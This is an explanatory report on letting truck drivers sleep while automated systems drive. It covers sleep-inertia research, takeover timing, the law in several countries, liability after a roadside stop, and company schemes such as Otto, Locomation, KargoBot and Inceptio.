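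Schwarze, Diederichs and colleagues (2023), in *Are Drivers Allowed to Sleep?*, tested 13 people three times each, once after 10 to 20 minutes of sleep, once after 30 to 60 minutes of sleep, and once after resting without sleeping. All of them napped regularly and had slept normally the night before. When an alarm rang, they spent two minutes adding two-digit numbers while the automated car moved slowly in a traffic jam. They then took over and drove 22 km on a motorway with little traffic.

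The drivers' position in the lane varied by about 25 centimetres whether or not they had slept. After the short sleep they completed an average of 21 sums, compared with between 22 and 23 after resting, and got about as many right. The difference was clearer in how sleepy they felt. On a scale from 1 (extremely alert) to 9 (very sleepy), they rated themselves at 7.2 after the short sleep, 6.7 after the long one and 5.2 after resting.

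Participants also braked 66 milliseconds later after the short sleep than after the long one. At 130 km/h, a car travels 2.4 metres in that time. This does not mean a longer nap is safer, because five of the 13 participants woke between four and 25 minutes before the alarm in the long session and so had time to recover before the test.

These findings are consistent with the severe problems that Wörle and colleagues saw, because the drivers in the traffic-jam experiment had been awake for more than three minutes before they took the wheel. By that point, the drivers in the earlier experiment had largely recovered their ability to stay in lane.

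The experiments also differed in how much people had slept beforehand. Schwarze and colleagues note that those with clear impairments used people who had slept only about four hours the night before. The road may have mattered too, since people can often perform simple, well-practised tasks while half awake, such as keeping to a lane on a quiet motorway, whereas a busy junction is harder to handle.

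An on-call truck driver who slept well at home and has just had five hours in the bunk may recover as quickly as the rested nappers. If the alarm wakes her an hour into her sleep after a run of bad nights, she would be closer to the volunteers who were short of sleep. A system used in both situations has to allow for the slower recovery.

### Why the "safe" times differ

Published waiting times differ mostly because they are for different abilities. A newly woken driver can press a button before they can hold a lane, and can hold a lane before they can react quickly enough to avoid a pedestrian.

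| What the time refers to | Time after the alarm or waking | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Pressing the takeover button, with a 30-second limit | 16.4 seconds on average | Tomzig and colleagues |
| Switching off the automation, with no time pressure | 1.5 minutes on average, about 3.5 at most | Diederichs and colleagues |
| Being able to act safely again | At least 2 minutes | heise online, on early Salsa results |
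| Getting over the worst of the lane-keeping problems | About 3 minutes | Wörle and colleagues |
| Holding a steady speed | At least 10 minutes | Wörle and colleagues |
| Returning to duty on an aircraft | 15–20 minutes, as a guideline | Tomzig and colleagues |
| Losing the last signs, such as sleepiness and a raised heart rate | At least 20–30 minutes in some cases | *The Potential of Napping in Automated Driving* |

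Drivers under no time pressure could adjust the seat, look around or just sit for a while, so their times are useful mainly for planning a comfortable handover.

Schwarze and colleagues report a similar takeover time of about three and a half minutes, but the experiment's schedule largely determined it, because the drivers had to do sums and the traffic jam did not begin to clear until about three minutes after the alarm. Their recommendation is more informative than this measurement. They consider three to four minutes enough to adjust the seat and take over comfortably, but suggest 10 to 15 minutes to allow for sleep inertia.

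For a planned motorway exit, there is little reason to choose one of the shorter times. The system is driving anyway, and a driver woken 20 minutes early loses only a small part of a six-hour sleep. But Hirsch and colleagues noticed that a long wait with nothing to do can make people drowsy again, so the driver would need to get up, move about and perhaps look over the route, and the system would have to check that she had not gone back to sleep.

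Drivers would probably wait less if they chose for themselves. Participants in the Würzburg and Audi survey expected to be fit to drive, on average, 6.8 minutes after waking on a commute and 11.1 minutes on an overnight holiday trip. Half of the answers for each trip were five minutes or less. Some participants expected to need no time, and one answered 90 minutes.

An average is also a poor basis for a fixed waiting time, because a vehicle has to be safe with its slowest drivers too. In the experiment without time pressure, the slowest takeover took more than twice as long as the average. The system could start with a generous wait and extend it if the driver still seemed groggy.

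### What might speed up recovery

Researchers have tested several remedies for sleep inertia, but hardly any of them in a vehicle. The Würzburg and Audi researchers' review found that music can improve alertness and performance after waking, particularly if it is melodic and the listener likes it. Bright or red light consistently makes people feel less sleepy, but its effect on performance is uncertain, perhaps because glare interferes with the task. Glare would be a serious drawback when driving at night.

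Cooling the hands or feet might also help. In one experiment, participants put a hand in iced water, which would be impractical in a cab.

The reviewers know of only one remedy that anyone has tested for drivers. In 2020, Wörle and colleagues had people do a mental exercise, a reaction game, in a driving simulator after waking. The game briefly made the drivers more alert but did not improve their wellbeing or motivation. The researchers did not report how well the participants drove, so it is unknown whether such exercises make a takeover safer.

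Choosing when to wake the driver could also prevent some of the grogginess. Tomzig and colleagues advise against waking people from N2 or N3. But N1 makes up no more than 5% of sleep, so a system that waited for it might not wake the driver before she had to take over. Waking her gradually could bring her into lighter sleep first. Simulated sunrises before the alarm have reduced sleep inertia in other settings, although it is unclear whether they do so by changing the stage of sleep. The vehicle would also have to recognise sleep stages without an EEG, and today's cameras cannot even distinguish sleep from rest.

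Stress may counteract sleep inertia, because adrenaline makes the heart beat faster and increases blood flow to the brain. A loud, alarming wake-up might therefore get a driver moving sooner. But Tomzig and colleagues warn that deliberately stressing drivers could harm their wellbeing and, over time, their job satisfaction, which would matter for someone woken this way several nights a week. Drivers in their experiment took over quickly but hurriedly, which suggests that such a wake-up might not improve their driving.

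### From short naps in cars to nights in trucks

No experiment that stated a sleeping time let people sleep for more than an hour. In the experiment with 24 drivers, the alarm never interrupted REM sleep, which becomes more common later in the night. An on-call truck driver might sleep for five or six hours and wake at a time when her body would normally stay asleep. She could be better rested than the volunteers and still take longer to become alert. Without experiments on full nights, nobody knows which would affect her driving more.

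Drivers in a simulator are also in no danger if they drift out of their lane, so they may take less care than they would on the road. But real traffic could make the takeover more stressful. Either way, the comparison between alert and newly woken drivers is more reliable than any exact number of minutes.

Trucks leave less room for error than the cars in these studies. In a 3.75-metre lane, a car 1.85 metres wide has 95 centimetres to spare on each side, while a truck 2.55 metres wide has only 60. A drift that would leave a car in its lane could take a truck over the line. A loaded truck also needs more distance to stop, so a late reaction matters more. Professional drivers have far more practice, which may help them with routine steering, but no published experiment appears to have measured how they drive a loaded truck just after being woken.

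Trucksales' *Scania researches sleep for safety* (2017) describes the nearest equivalent on real roads, a project that the Swedish National Road and Transport Research Institute led with the truck maker Scania. Ten drivers took turns in a Scania truck over 24 days, covering 460 km a day. On the first of two days, each drove half the distance and, to imitate automation, spent the other half in the passenger seat while someone else drove. The two were not allowed to speak. On the second day, each driver drove the whole way alone.

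Electrodes and cameras tracked the drivers' condition, and the drivers rated their own drowsiness every five minutes. They also took simulator tests before and after the trips. The researchers wanted to find out how much riding along would rest a driver, and they did not wake anyone to take the wheel.

The Salsa project, which includes trucks, may come closer. The Würzburg and Audi researchers plan to try wake-up methods and remedies for sleep inertia in simulators, then in prototype vehicles on test tracks. The plans do not specify whether professional drivers will take part or how long they will sleep.

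## Where does the law let a driver sleep?

As of late 2026, the law generally lets people sleep in a moving vehicle only if they are legally passengers. Anyone classed as the driver must stay awake, even with nothing to do for hours. No major market appears to have rules for someone who is a passenger for most of the night and the driver for the last few kilometres.

Several kinds of law affect a sleeping driver. Approval rules set out what a manufacturer must show before it can sell a vehicle, traffic law sets out what the person aboard must do, and liability law determines who pays after a crash. A truck could meet every approval rule for driving on its own, and its driver could still break traffic law by sleeping.

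The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, which binds most European countries, requires every moving vehicle to have a driver. An amendment in force since July 2022 allows an automated system to satisfy that requirement if it complies with national law. Each country therefore decides whether a driver may sleep.

### Systems that need an awake driver

A driver may not sleep while using a Level 2 system. UN Regulation 171, which covers these systems, leaves responsibility with the driver. It includes a warning that drivers supervise a system less as it improves, and may even mistake it for full automation.

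UN Regulation 157 covers Level 3 systems that keep a vehicle in its lane on motorways. The version in force since 4 January 2023 allows speeds of up to 130 km/h (United Nations, *UN Regulation No. 157*, 2023). The driver may look away from the road, but the system must keep checking that she is in her seat, belted and able to take over.

A driver counts as available only if she has shown at least two signs of it in the past 30 seconds, such as blinking, open eyes, a deliberate movement of the head or body, or use of the vehicle's controls. If the system cannot confirm two signs, it must warn her at once. If she does not respond within 15 seconds, it must issue a handover request and then wait at least ten seconds before it starts to stop the vehicle.

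Together, these limits give the latest time the rules allow for each step after a driver falls asleep at 90 km/h.

| Time since the last signs of availability | What the system does | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| 30 s | Warns the driver | 750 m |
| 45 s | Issues a handover request | 1,125 m |
| 49 s | Makes the request more urgent | 1,225 m |
| 55 s | May begin to stop the vehicle | 1,375 m |

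A system that detects closed eyes sooner will act sooner. After a severe fault, it may begin stopping the vehicle immediately. Before a planned event such as the end of the motorway, it has to request that the driver take over early enough that it can still stop in time if the driver doesn't respond.

While stopping, the vehicle switches on its hazard lights and normally brakes no harder than 4 m/s². It may stop in its own lane, although some systems can move to the hard shoulder. The driver can still take over while it slows down.

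Under these rules, a driver who dozes off triggers a stop in under a minute, well before a sleeper would be fit to take over. A truck driver could not use her bunk at all, because the system must request a handover once she has been out of her seat for more than a second.

### The UN rules adopted in June 2026

The broader UN rules adopted on 24 June 2026 also cover systems that need no driver. The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, the UN body that writes common vehicle rules, adopted them as two closely matching texts because its members belong to two treaties.

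UN Regulation 185 is for countries that approve vehicles before sale and accept each other's approvals. About 60 countries do this, including Japan, Britain, Germany and France, according to The Japan News' *U.N. Plans to Set Safety Regulation Standards on Automated Driving* (2026). Global Technical Regulation 26 is also for countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. Each country decides how much of this global regulation to bring into national law, according to the *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road safety regulator.

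Regulation 185 covers trucks and buses as well as cars, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle regulation. The draft that The Japan News quoted required safety "at least equivalent to that of a competent and careful human driver", but set no strict numerical targets. Manufacturers must present a safety case, which Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes as a structured, evidence-based argument that the vehicle is safe enough to sell.

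SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) sets out a proposal for the UN guidance that separates two kinds of automated feature, which is the important distinction for a sleeping driver. An ADSF-1 feature can rely on a "fallback user", a person who takes over when the system cannot continue. An ADSF-2 feature needs no fallback user, although people may still be aboard. Under the proposal, both must aim to stop in a safe place when the vehicle leaves its operating conditions.

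A sleeping driver could hardly serve as the fallback user for ADSF-1. The rules require that person to be "suitably engaged" before the system hands over, and one sign of engagement is where they are looking. The drafters' guidance, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, lists the places that count, including the windscreen, mirrors and instruments.

The on-call truck fits ADSF-2 better, since it can finish the fallback while she sleeps. But she must still take the wheel at the end of the motorway, and the rules for that moment are unsettled. In October 2026 Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council, a campaign group, proposed several changes to them. These proposals are not yet law, and GlobalAutoRegs' summaries of them do not mention sleep, but four would affect a driver who has just woken:

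- An ADSF-2 system could begin to hand over only if it could establish that the person was available to drive. The proposers fear that manufacturers could read the present wording as an order to hand over whenever someone asks.
- An early notice to get ready would not count as the start of the handover. A truck could wake its driver 20 minutes before the exit without starting the clock.
- The person would have to be in a physical position to operate the controls and show an appropriate response to the handover. Their gaze could move between several relevant areas instead of staying on one.
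- If the person was still not suitably engaged when the time ran out, the system would have to call off the handover and bring the vehicle to a minimal risk stop. If the person had asked to take over, it could simply carry on driving.

The third change would improve on a test of gaze alone, which a groggy driver could pass by staring through the windscreen, but it would still not measure sleep inertia.

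Regulation 185 is also not yet in force. The treaty notice that the United Nations (2026) issued on 30 July gives countries six months to object, and the regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them do. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reported in July that the regulation would take effect sooner, in about a month.

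### Countries where the driver must stay receptive

Germany changed its road traffic act in 2017 to let drivers turn away from the road while an automated system drives. They must remain *wahrnehmungsbereit*, or "ready to perceive", so that they can take over without delay when the system prompts them or when it should be obvious to them that it can no longer handle the driving. Someone who is asleep can't respond in either case. The person who switched the system on also remains the legal driver while it is in control.

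The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which applies in Great Britain, creates the role of "user-in-charge", a person in the vehicle who is in a position to control it but is not doing so. While the system drives, the user-in-charge cannot be prosecuted for how it drives. That protection ends if the system issues a "transition demand", the Act's term for a handover request, and the time allowed for taking over runs out.

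The system must give the user-in-charge enough time to prepare to take over and must deal safely with a failure to respond, but this does not permit the user-in-charge to sleep. The Law Commissions, the law-reform bodies whose 2022 report led to the Act, expected the user-in-charge to stay receptive to a transition demand.

The definition of a user-in-charge is also hard to apply to a truck with a bunk. A driver asleep in a reclined driver's seat might still be in a position to control the vehicle, but one lying in the bunk probably would not be. If the driver in the bunk isn't the user-in-charge, the truck needs approval to travel without one.

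Shenzhen, in southern China, has a stricter rule. Its 2022 regulation on intelligent connected vehicles requires the driver of a Level 3 or Level 4 vehicle to sit in the driver's seat, monitor the vehicle and its surroundings, and be ready to take over. A driver who slept would break the rule even in a Level 4 truck that could stop itself.

China's first mandatory safety standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems takes effect on 1 July 2027, according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an unofficial guide whose compiler used AI tools and warns that it is not authoritative. A draft revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law has a separate chapter on automated vehicles and would require new models to pass a test of whether they obey traffic rules. The legislature had given the draft only a first reading by late August.

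### Countries where a sleeper can be a passenger

Germany added a second set of rules in 2021 for vehicles that need no driver within an approved operating area. Under these rules, a person aboard is a passenger and may sleep. In place of a driver, the vehicle needs a "technical supervisor" who can approve manoeuvres or switch the system off, usually from a control room. The on-call driver could not fill that role from her bunk, so the haulier would have to pay a supervisor as well as her.

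European Union approval law has a vehicle category close to the overnight truck. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) covers fully automated vehicles, which do not need a system to monitor the driver's availability. As issued, it included "dual mode" vehicles, which have a driver's seat for manual driving but drive without supervision in automated mode. A manufacturer could use this category to get a truck approved, but national law would still determine what the person aboard may do.

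In Great Britain, the equivalent is a journey with "no user-in-charge". A licensed operator must oversee the vehicle and deal with problems such as breakdowns, while the people aboard are passengers. A haulier could become a licensed operator or hire one. In 2025 the government aimed to bring the Act fully into effect in the second half of 2027, so this option was not yet generally available in late 2026.

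The United States has no federal traffic code, and state laws differ. Texas and Florida allow highly automated vehicles to travel with nobody aboard, subject to conditions. In Texas, the owner of the automated driving system counts as the operator under traffic law, whether or not the owner is in the vehicle. In Florida, the system itself generally counts as the operator. Since the law doesn't require anyone to be aboard, a person in the bunk could presumably sleep. Some other states have restricted automated trucks or tried to require a human aboard.

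Even where the law lets a truck driver sleep, that sleep may not count as rest, because she can be a passenger under traffic law while still being at work under her contract.

### What the American truck bill would change

A single federal framework for automated trucks could replace much of this variety. In May 2026 the leading Republican and Democrat on the House transport committee released the BUILD America 250 Act, a five-year transport bill with a section on automated commercial vehicles. The trade publication FreightWaves described the bill's main provisions at the time.

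At Levels 4 and 5, the manufacturer would take on a human driver's normal duties for driving in real time. It would have to certify that its system was at least as safe as a human-driven truck and support this with a safety case. The truck would also have to be able to stop safely when it reached the limits of its operating conditions.

The bill also covers the "fallback-ready users" familiar from Level 3. Those who drive would need a commercial driver's licence and have to follow the existing federal rules for truck drivers. Time they spent monitoring a truck would count as driving time.

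None of these provisions covers the on-call driver's whole trip. While she sleeps in a Level 4 truck, she neither drives nor monitors, and the manufacturer has the driver's duties. When she takes the wheel to leave the motorway, she is an ordinary truck driver and needs the licence. FreightWaves' account mentions no duty to wake up between these two stages.

The requirement for a human operator aboard trucks carrying certain hazardous materials raises a similar problem. If the operator is there to handle a leak or warn the emergency services, a sleeping one would have to wake up first. An operator who is there to watch the driving could not sleep at all. The FreightWaves account does not make clear which role the operator has.

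The bill was a proposal when FreightWaves described it, and Congress had until 30 September 2026 to replace the expiring transport law. Even if the bill passed by then, nothing on the road would change immediately, because the Department of Transportation would have two years to write the safety standard, which might not be ready until autumn 2028. State laws would not disappear at once either, because the bill would put them through an existing process of federal review.

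### Who answers when the driver does not wake?

Suppose the driver on the overnight run sleeps through the alarm before her exit. The truck finds no space at the last rest area, pulls onto the hard shoulder and switches on its hazard lights. Ten minutes later a van drifts out of its lane and hits the truck, and the van's driver is badly hurt.

**In Germany**, he can claim first against the haulier, as the truck's registered keeper. A keeper is liable for injuries arising from a vehicle's operation even when not at fault, and German courts generally treat a vehicle that has stopped on a motorway as still in operation. The haulier's insurer would handle the claim. For automated driving, this liability is limited to €10 million for deaths and injuries, twice the usual figure.

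A court could still reduce the van driver's compensation, possibly to nothing. It would weigh both vehicles' contributions to the crash, and his van was also in operation when he steered it into the stationary truck. If a fault in the automated system had caused the truck to stop somewhere dangerous, the insurer could try to recover its money from the manufacturer.

The sleeping driver's legal position depends on how the authorities approved the truck. If they approved it to run without a driver, she was a passenger and had no duty under traffic law to answer the alarm. When a vehicle makes a minimal risk stop, German law requires the technical supervisor to contact the people aboard immediately and take steps to protect traffic. A supervisor who did nothing for ten minutes could be personally at fault.

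If the truck was approved only for a system that needs a receptive driver, she was still the driver. The law would presume her at fault unless she proved otherwise, which she could hardly do after sleeping through a handover request.

**In Texas**, the van driver would normally have to prove that someone was negligent or that the truck was defective. He could sue the haulier, the developer of the automated system, the truck maker or the sleeping driver, and a jury would divide responsibility among everyone involved. If the jury put more than half the blame on the van driver, he would get nothing. Treating the system's owner as the operator helps settle who gets a traffic ticket, but it does not decide his claim.

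The federal bill would not settle who is liable either. It gives the manufacturer the driver's duties at Level 4, but according to FreightWaves it neither creates nor limits strict liability and leaves the usual defences in place. The van driver's lawyer could argue that choosing where to stop was part of the driving and therefore the manufacturer's job. The manufacturer could reply that the truck stopped as designed and that the haulier should have employed a driver who would wake when called.

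Neither legal system has a clear answer to that reply. An employer can require an on-call driver to get up when the alarm sounds, but a duty to her employer is not automatically a duty to other road users. If the law treats her as a passenger, her failure to wake may be only a breach of contract. A court might instead decide that someone paid to take over must take reasonable care to be able to do so, for example by not taking a sleeping pill.

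The UN rules require manufacturers to report certain failures to reach a minimal risk stop. But SAE's *ADS* (2026) points out that manufacturers need not report a completed stop merely because the location was unsafe, and that the rules do not define an unsafe location. The authorities would probably hear about the van crash because it was a serious accident. If the van had missed the truck by a metre, they might never have learned that the truck had stopped in a bad place.

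After a stop, someone also has to secure the truck and decide when it can move again. A human driver would put on a reflective vest and set out a warning triangle, but it is unclear who must do this when the only person aboard is a sleeping passenger. Shanghai partly addresses this for driverless test vehicles by requiring the operator to send staff to a stranded vehicle within 15 minutes, according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards*.

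*Automated vehicles* (2026) explains that under the EU rules, a vehicle may leave a minimal risk stop only after the system's own checks, or a person aboard or in a control room, have confirmed that the cause of the stop is gone. This works well for a blocked sensor. But if the vehicle stopped because the driver did not wake, she might be the one to confirm that she is now fit to drive.

In a paper for the October 2026 UN talks, the UK listed what must happen after a stop as one of the open questions. In November seven members of the UN forum, including China, the EU and the United States, asked for authority to prepare further amendments. Under their timetable, the last drafts would be due by January 2029.

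## How have trucking companies planned to use the driver's sleep?

Developers of automated trucks wanted to use the hours when a truck stands idle because its driver has to rest. A truck earns money only while it moves. In the United States, a driver may drive for 11 hours and must then take 10 hours off. If the driver is alone, the truck and its load spend those 10 hours parked in a rest area.

At a steady 80 km/h, a 1,500 km trip takes 1,500 ÷ 80 = 18.75 hours, whether the driver or the automated system is driving. This ignores fuel stops and short breaks.

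| Who is aboard | How the hours add up | Trip time | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lone driver | 11 h driving + 10 h off + 7.75 h driving | 28.75 h | 1 |
| A team | 18.75 h driving, shared | 18.75 h | 2 |
| An on-call driver | 18.75 h, with the system driving while she sleeps | 18.75 h | 1 |

A driver working alone covers 880 km before she has to stop. A team can keep going because one driver sleeps while the other drives, but the trucking company has to pay both. An on-call driver could match the team's time by herself if the law counted her sleep in the moving truck as rest.

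Saving ten hours would let a truck make about 50% more trips, if there were loads for it to carry. MIT Technology Review (2017) put the price of a new long-haul truck at about $150,000 and the driver's share of the cost per mile at a third, so trucking companies had reason to want to run each truck for more hours and employ fewer drivers.

A lone driver can finish a trip of less than 880 km without the long break. The imaginary overnight run is short enough that its driver could legally drive the whole way, so her sleep mainly affects how soon she can drive again.

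Companies have since tried several ways of keeping the truck moving, with the driver in the bunk, in a second truck, awake at the wheel, or at home. None of these companies appears to have carried freight in a truck whose driver was asleep on call.

### A driver in the bunk

Otto, a San Francisco start-up, had the plan most like the truck journey at the start of this report. Former Google employees founded the company in January 2016 and had a self-driving truck on the road by March. They planned to sell a self-driving kit for existing trucks, mainly to owner-operators, who drive their own trucks and often work alone. According to Fortune (2016), the owner could sleep while the truck drove, without paying a second driver.

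Eric Berdinis, Otto's product lead, gave the example of a driver who falls asleep in El Paso and wakes nine hours later in Dallas, according to Transport Topics' *Otto’s Autonomous Trucks Drive Almost 24/7 to Refine Technology of Tomorrow*. The driver would still handle everything off the highway, including getting on and off it, refuelling, loading and unloading, and talking to police at weigh stations. Even if the law counted all nine hours as rest, they would fall an hour short of the ten-hour break, so the driver might need more time off before starting a full shift.

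Transport Topics' *Self-Driving Trucks?* described the planned system as Level 4. Similarly, Berdinis told MIT Technology Review that Otto would not release it while any situation still required a human to take control immediately. The company estimated that a driver resting in the back could need up to 30 seconds to get oriented in the driver's seat, but later researchers suggested two minutes or more for someone who had been asleep.

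In October 2016 an Otto truck carried 2,000 cases of beer about 200 km down a Colorado motorway. Its only driver sat awake in the sleeper berth and did not touch the controls. According to Oil & Energy Online, he monitored the system from the back for most of the trip.

Otto also limited the risks of the trip. The driver drove the truck to and from the motorway himself, a car went ahead to keep the right-hand lane clear, and cars carrying Otto staff and state police surrounded the truck. The run showed that the truck could hold its lane for 200 km with an empty driver's seat, but it did not test whether a driver could safely sleep in ordinary traffic or how the truck would wake the driver.

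On all of Otto's other tests, a professional driver sat at the wheel and another employee rode along. Greg Murphy, one of the drivers, switched the system off whenever he saw debris or roadworks. Otto was promising its customers rest, but Murphy told MIT Technology Review that his job as a safety observer took so much concentration that it was harder than normal driving.

Otto expected its sleeping-driver stage to last for years. In August 2016, its co-founder Lior Ron said the system would be ready in much less than five years. Berdinis later said trucks with no driver were at least a decade away. By those estimates, drivers would have been sleeping in Otto trucks by 2021 and still been aboard in 2026.

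Uber bought Otto in August 2016 for a reported $680 million and soon changed the plan. By early 2018 it was testing a relay between hubs, in which the driver would not be aboard for the long stretch. *Uber hits brakes on self-driving trucks* (2018) reported that the company ended the truck programme that July to concentrate on cars. Uber sold its whole self-driving division to Aurora, another developer, in early 2021.

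TuSimple, a company based in San Diego and Beijing, planned something similar for China. According to MIT Technology Review's *China's Driverless Trucks Are Revving Their Engines*, some long trips there needed two or even three drivers, and automation would let one driver make the trip and sleep on the long motorway stretches. TuSimple put drivers at about 40% of a Chinese haulier's costs, so using one or two fewer per trip would have cut a large expense.

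In late 2016 the company was still collecting data from manually driven trucks. It hoped to demonstrate the technology early in 2017 and to run a commercial demonstration in 2018. Its account of the plan did not cover how the truck would wake the driver, or what the driver would do if the truck stopped halfway.

TuSimple then worked towards driverless trucks, and in December 2021 it ran one on public roads in Arizona with nobody aboard. There is no sign that it had put a sleeping driver into service before then. By December 2023 it was preparing to shut down its American trucking business, according to IEEE Spectrum's *This Year, Autonomous Trucks Will Take to the Road*, and ABI Research reports that the company has since left trucking altogether.

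### A driver resting in the second truck

Locomation, a Pittsburgh company founded in 2018, kept one driver awake at all times. Its Autonomous Relay Convoy had two trucks with a driver in each. One driver drove the lead truck, and an electronic link let the second truck follow by itself while its driver rested in the sleeper berth. From time to time the trucks changed places so that the rested driver took the lead.

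FreightWaves describes a typical pattern in which the drivers swapped roles after 500 miles (about 805 km). At 80 km/h that takes ten hours, which is within the 11-hour driving limit and just long enough for the other driver's ten-hour break. The company expected each pair of trucks to run for 20 to 22 hours a day.

On the 1,500 km trip, each driver would lead for about 9.4 hours and rest for as long. The two loads would arrive after 18.75 hours with one driver per load, the same as for a single truck with an on-call driver. Automating the driving would be easier, because the lead driver would watch the road and choose the path for both trucks. But the haulier would need two loads going the same way at the same time.

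The trucks also needed permission to drive close together. James Murphy, Locomation's head of government affairs, argued in *Neutral Statement on SB 546* (2022), the company's submission on a Kansas bill, that laws on following distance allow for slow human reactions, which a linked truck does not have. He said 28 other states already let the following trucks in a convoy drive closer. He did not explain what the resting driver would have to do if the link failed.

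This gap matters because the second truck would then have no leader to copy. Unless it could stop safely on its own, its driver would have to stay awake, and the convoy would save no rest time.

In an eight-day pilot, two Locomation trucks pulled freight trailers for the haulier Wilson Logistics on a 420-mile route between Portland, Oregon, and Nampa, Idaho. According to Heavy Duty Trucking, the haulier's founder, Darrel Wilson, said only that the rear driver would "probably" be able to go off duty one day if the concept proved itself. The pilot is therefore not evidence that anyone slept in the second truck.

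In August 2022 Locomation agreed to supply Stevens Trucking, an Oklahoma haulier, with a system that Transport Topics described as Level 2. If that label applied to the second truck, its driver would have had to watch the road throughout. In February 2023 Locomation demonstrated a convoy that drove nearly 200 miles from Pittsburgh to Erie and back, with a safety driver in the second truck (Lockridge, 2023, *Locomation*).

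By then Locomation was running out of money. That month it laid off much of its staff but denied that it was closing. It had raised $105 million since its founding, according to FreightWaves' *Autonomous platooning startup Locomation denies reports of its demise*, but one of the company's vice presidents said it could not raise enough to get the product ready for commercial use. It closed later in 2023, according to Transport Topics' *Who's Still In Autonomous Trucking?* (2024). Its failure shows that investors lost interest, but doesn't show whether the second driver could have slept safely.

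### Convoys with nobody in the following trucks

KargoBot, a Chinese company, also puts a human driver in the first truck but aims to run the others with no one on board. It calls this a hybrid convoy, and other Chinese developers call the same arrangement "1+N", for one lead truck and any number of followers. The lead driver, whom the company calls the "captain", has to stay awake to drive her own truck and make decisions for the convoy.

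Wei Junqing, KargoBot's chief executive, has said that the convoy could cut labour costs by up to 83% and energy costs by 10% (Chinese Academy of Engineering, 2025). The labour figure is the saving from using one driver instead of six for six trucks, since 5 ÷ 6 is about 83%. It presumably leaves out the cost of technicians and control-room staff.

The convoy lets each driver move more freight, but the driver still has to rest. Under the American limits, a lone lead driver on the 1,500 km trip would have to stop after 880 km, and the five driverless trucks would wait with her for ten hours. To keep the convoy moving, the company would have to put a second driver in the lead truck or have a fresh one meet it on the way. Two drivers for six loads would still be far fewer than the six Locomation would have needed.

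KargoBot's trucks carry freight. China Daily's *Ordos celebrates delivery of largest new energy L4 autonomous trucks* (2024) reported that the company delivered 100 trucks in September 2024 in Ordos, a coal-mining region of Inner Mongolia. 42HOW's *Can L4 Freight Achieve Sustainability Without Burning Money?* (2026) reports a fleet of more than 400. The 42HOW article, a machine translation that relies on the company's own figures, gives the distance driven as 45 million km in some places and 4.5 million km in another.

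It is harder to establish how often the follower trucks run with no one aboard. KargoBot's January 2025 permit in Beijing covered "driverless" followers but required safety staff aboard, according to Gasgoo's *KargoBot greenlighted for truck platooning test with driverless follow vehicles in Beijing* (2025). On a press trip in September 2026, safety staff sat in the driver's seats of the follower trucks.

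DoNews' *人类司机不够，无人重卡来凑* (2026) describes that trip, which covered more than 100 km of motorway and village roads near Ordos in an hour and a half. Nobody had to take over, but the reporter cautioned that one such ride does not prove the trucks are safe. In commercial service, according to the article, the following trucks have nobody on board.

Pony.ai, another Chinese developer, has worked with the truck maker SANY on a convoy in which one person oversees up to five trucks, according to Trans.INFO's *One driver, five trucks*. The BBC's *On board the driverless lorries hoping to transform China's transport industry* describes a ride in a Pony.ai convoy between Beijing and the port of Tianjin. Every lorry still had a safety driver, as government rules required. One driver said he would have to take back control immediately in an emergency, which he could not have done from a bunk.

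KargoBot is developing a truck without a cab. If it replaces the current follower trucks, the new followers will have no seat for a safety driver and no bunk for a resting one.

### One awake driver on a route that used two

Some Chinese hauliers have dropped the second driver without letting the first one sleep. Inceptio, a Chinese developer, supplies a system that steers, brakes and accelerates on motorways. DoNews classes it as "Level 2+", which means the driver has to watch the road for the whole trip.

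*Behind the wheel of an Inceptio autonomous truck on a 900km haul* (James, 2024) follows one such trip from Shanghai to Jinan for the parcel company Deppon Express. The driver, Shuangying Li, had driven heavy trucks for 12 years and had always shared trips of this length with a colleague, but he made this one alone. He left at 7:58 on a February morning and arrived 12 hours and 51 minutes later, after 896 km.

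The system was on for 97.71% of the distance, so Li drove about 20 km himself. He drove at both ends of the trip and for about ten minutes around a long bridge over the Yangtze, where the crosswind was strong. The system stayed on through rain, fog and a 3 km tunnel.

At a steady 80 km/h, 896 km would take 11.2 hours, just over the American driving limit for one driver. The real trip was slower, and Li stopped at a service area, but James does not say how long he stopped. Under the American limits, Li would have needed at least 1 hour and 51 minutes of breaks to finish the trip in one shift, because all the time he spent watching the system would count as driving.

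Hauliers can therefore use Level 2 to run with one fewer driver only on trips that one person can make while awake. On the 1,500 km trip, Li would have to stop the truck for the night. Inceptio says its system makes long days more bearable. It reports that Li showed few signs of drowsiness, and that studies found 35% less physical fatigue and 11% less mental fatigue among its users than among drivers without the system. James does not name the studies or describe their methods, and a less tired driver might still not watch the road well.

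Unlike Otto's kit, this design went into regular use. Deppon had used it since September 2021, and by early 2024 Inceptio counted more than 50,000 trips on 340 routes. Inceptio does not say how many of those trips would otherwise have had two drivers.

In June 2026 an engineer at the truck maker Shaanxi Automobile described the same division of labour across China. He said in Xinhua's *From test grounds to worksites, China scales up real-world deployment* that the systems assist drivers on long-haul motorways, while trucks drive themselves in closed areas such as mines and ports.

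### Relays between motorway hubs

In a relay, people drive only the first and last parts of the trip. A local driver collects a trailer from the customer and takes it to a transfer hub beside the motorway. An automated tractor, the front part of the truck with the engine and cab, then hauls the trailer to another hub hundreds of kilometres away, where a second local driver collects it for delivery. Once the system is fully developed, nobody needs to be aboard for the long stretch, and both drivers can sleep at home.

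Suppose that on the 1,500 km trip, each hub is 50 km from the customer. The automated tractor covers 1,400 km in 17.5 hours, and each local driver covers 50 km. Even if traffic slows the local drivers to 50 km/h, each drives for only an hour. At that speed, the whole trip takes 19.5 hours plus the time for two trailer changes, but neither local trip takes a driver's full shift.

After buying Otto, Uber tried exchanging trailers between human-driven and self-driving trucks in Arizona. Transport Topics' *Uber’s Self-Driving Trucks Now Hauling Freight in Arizona* gives the example of a driver from Los Angeles who hauled a load to Topock, just over the Arizona border, swapped trailers with a self-driving truck, and drove back with a new load, getting home for dinner. Fortune (2018) reported that Uber wanted drivers to move from cross-country trips to short ones around cities.

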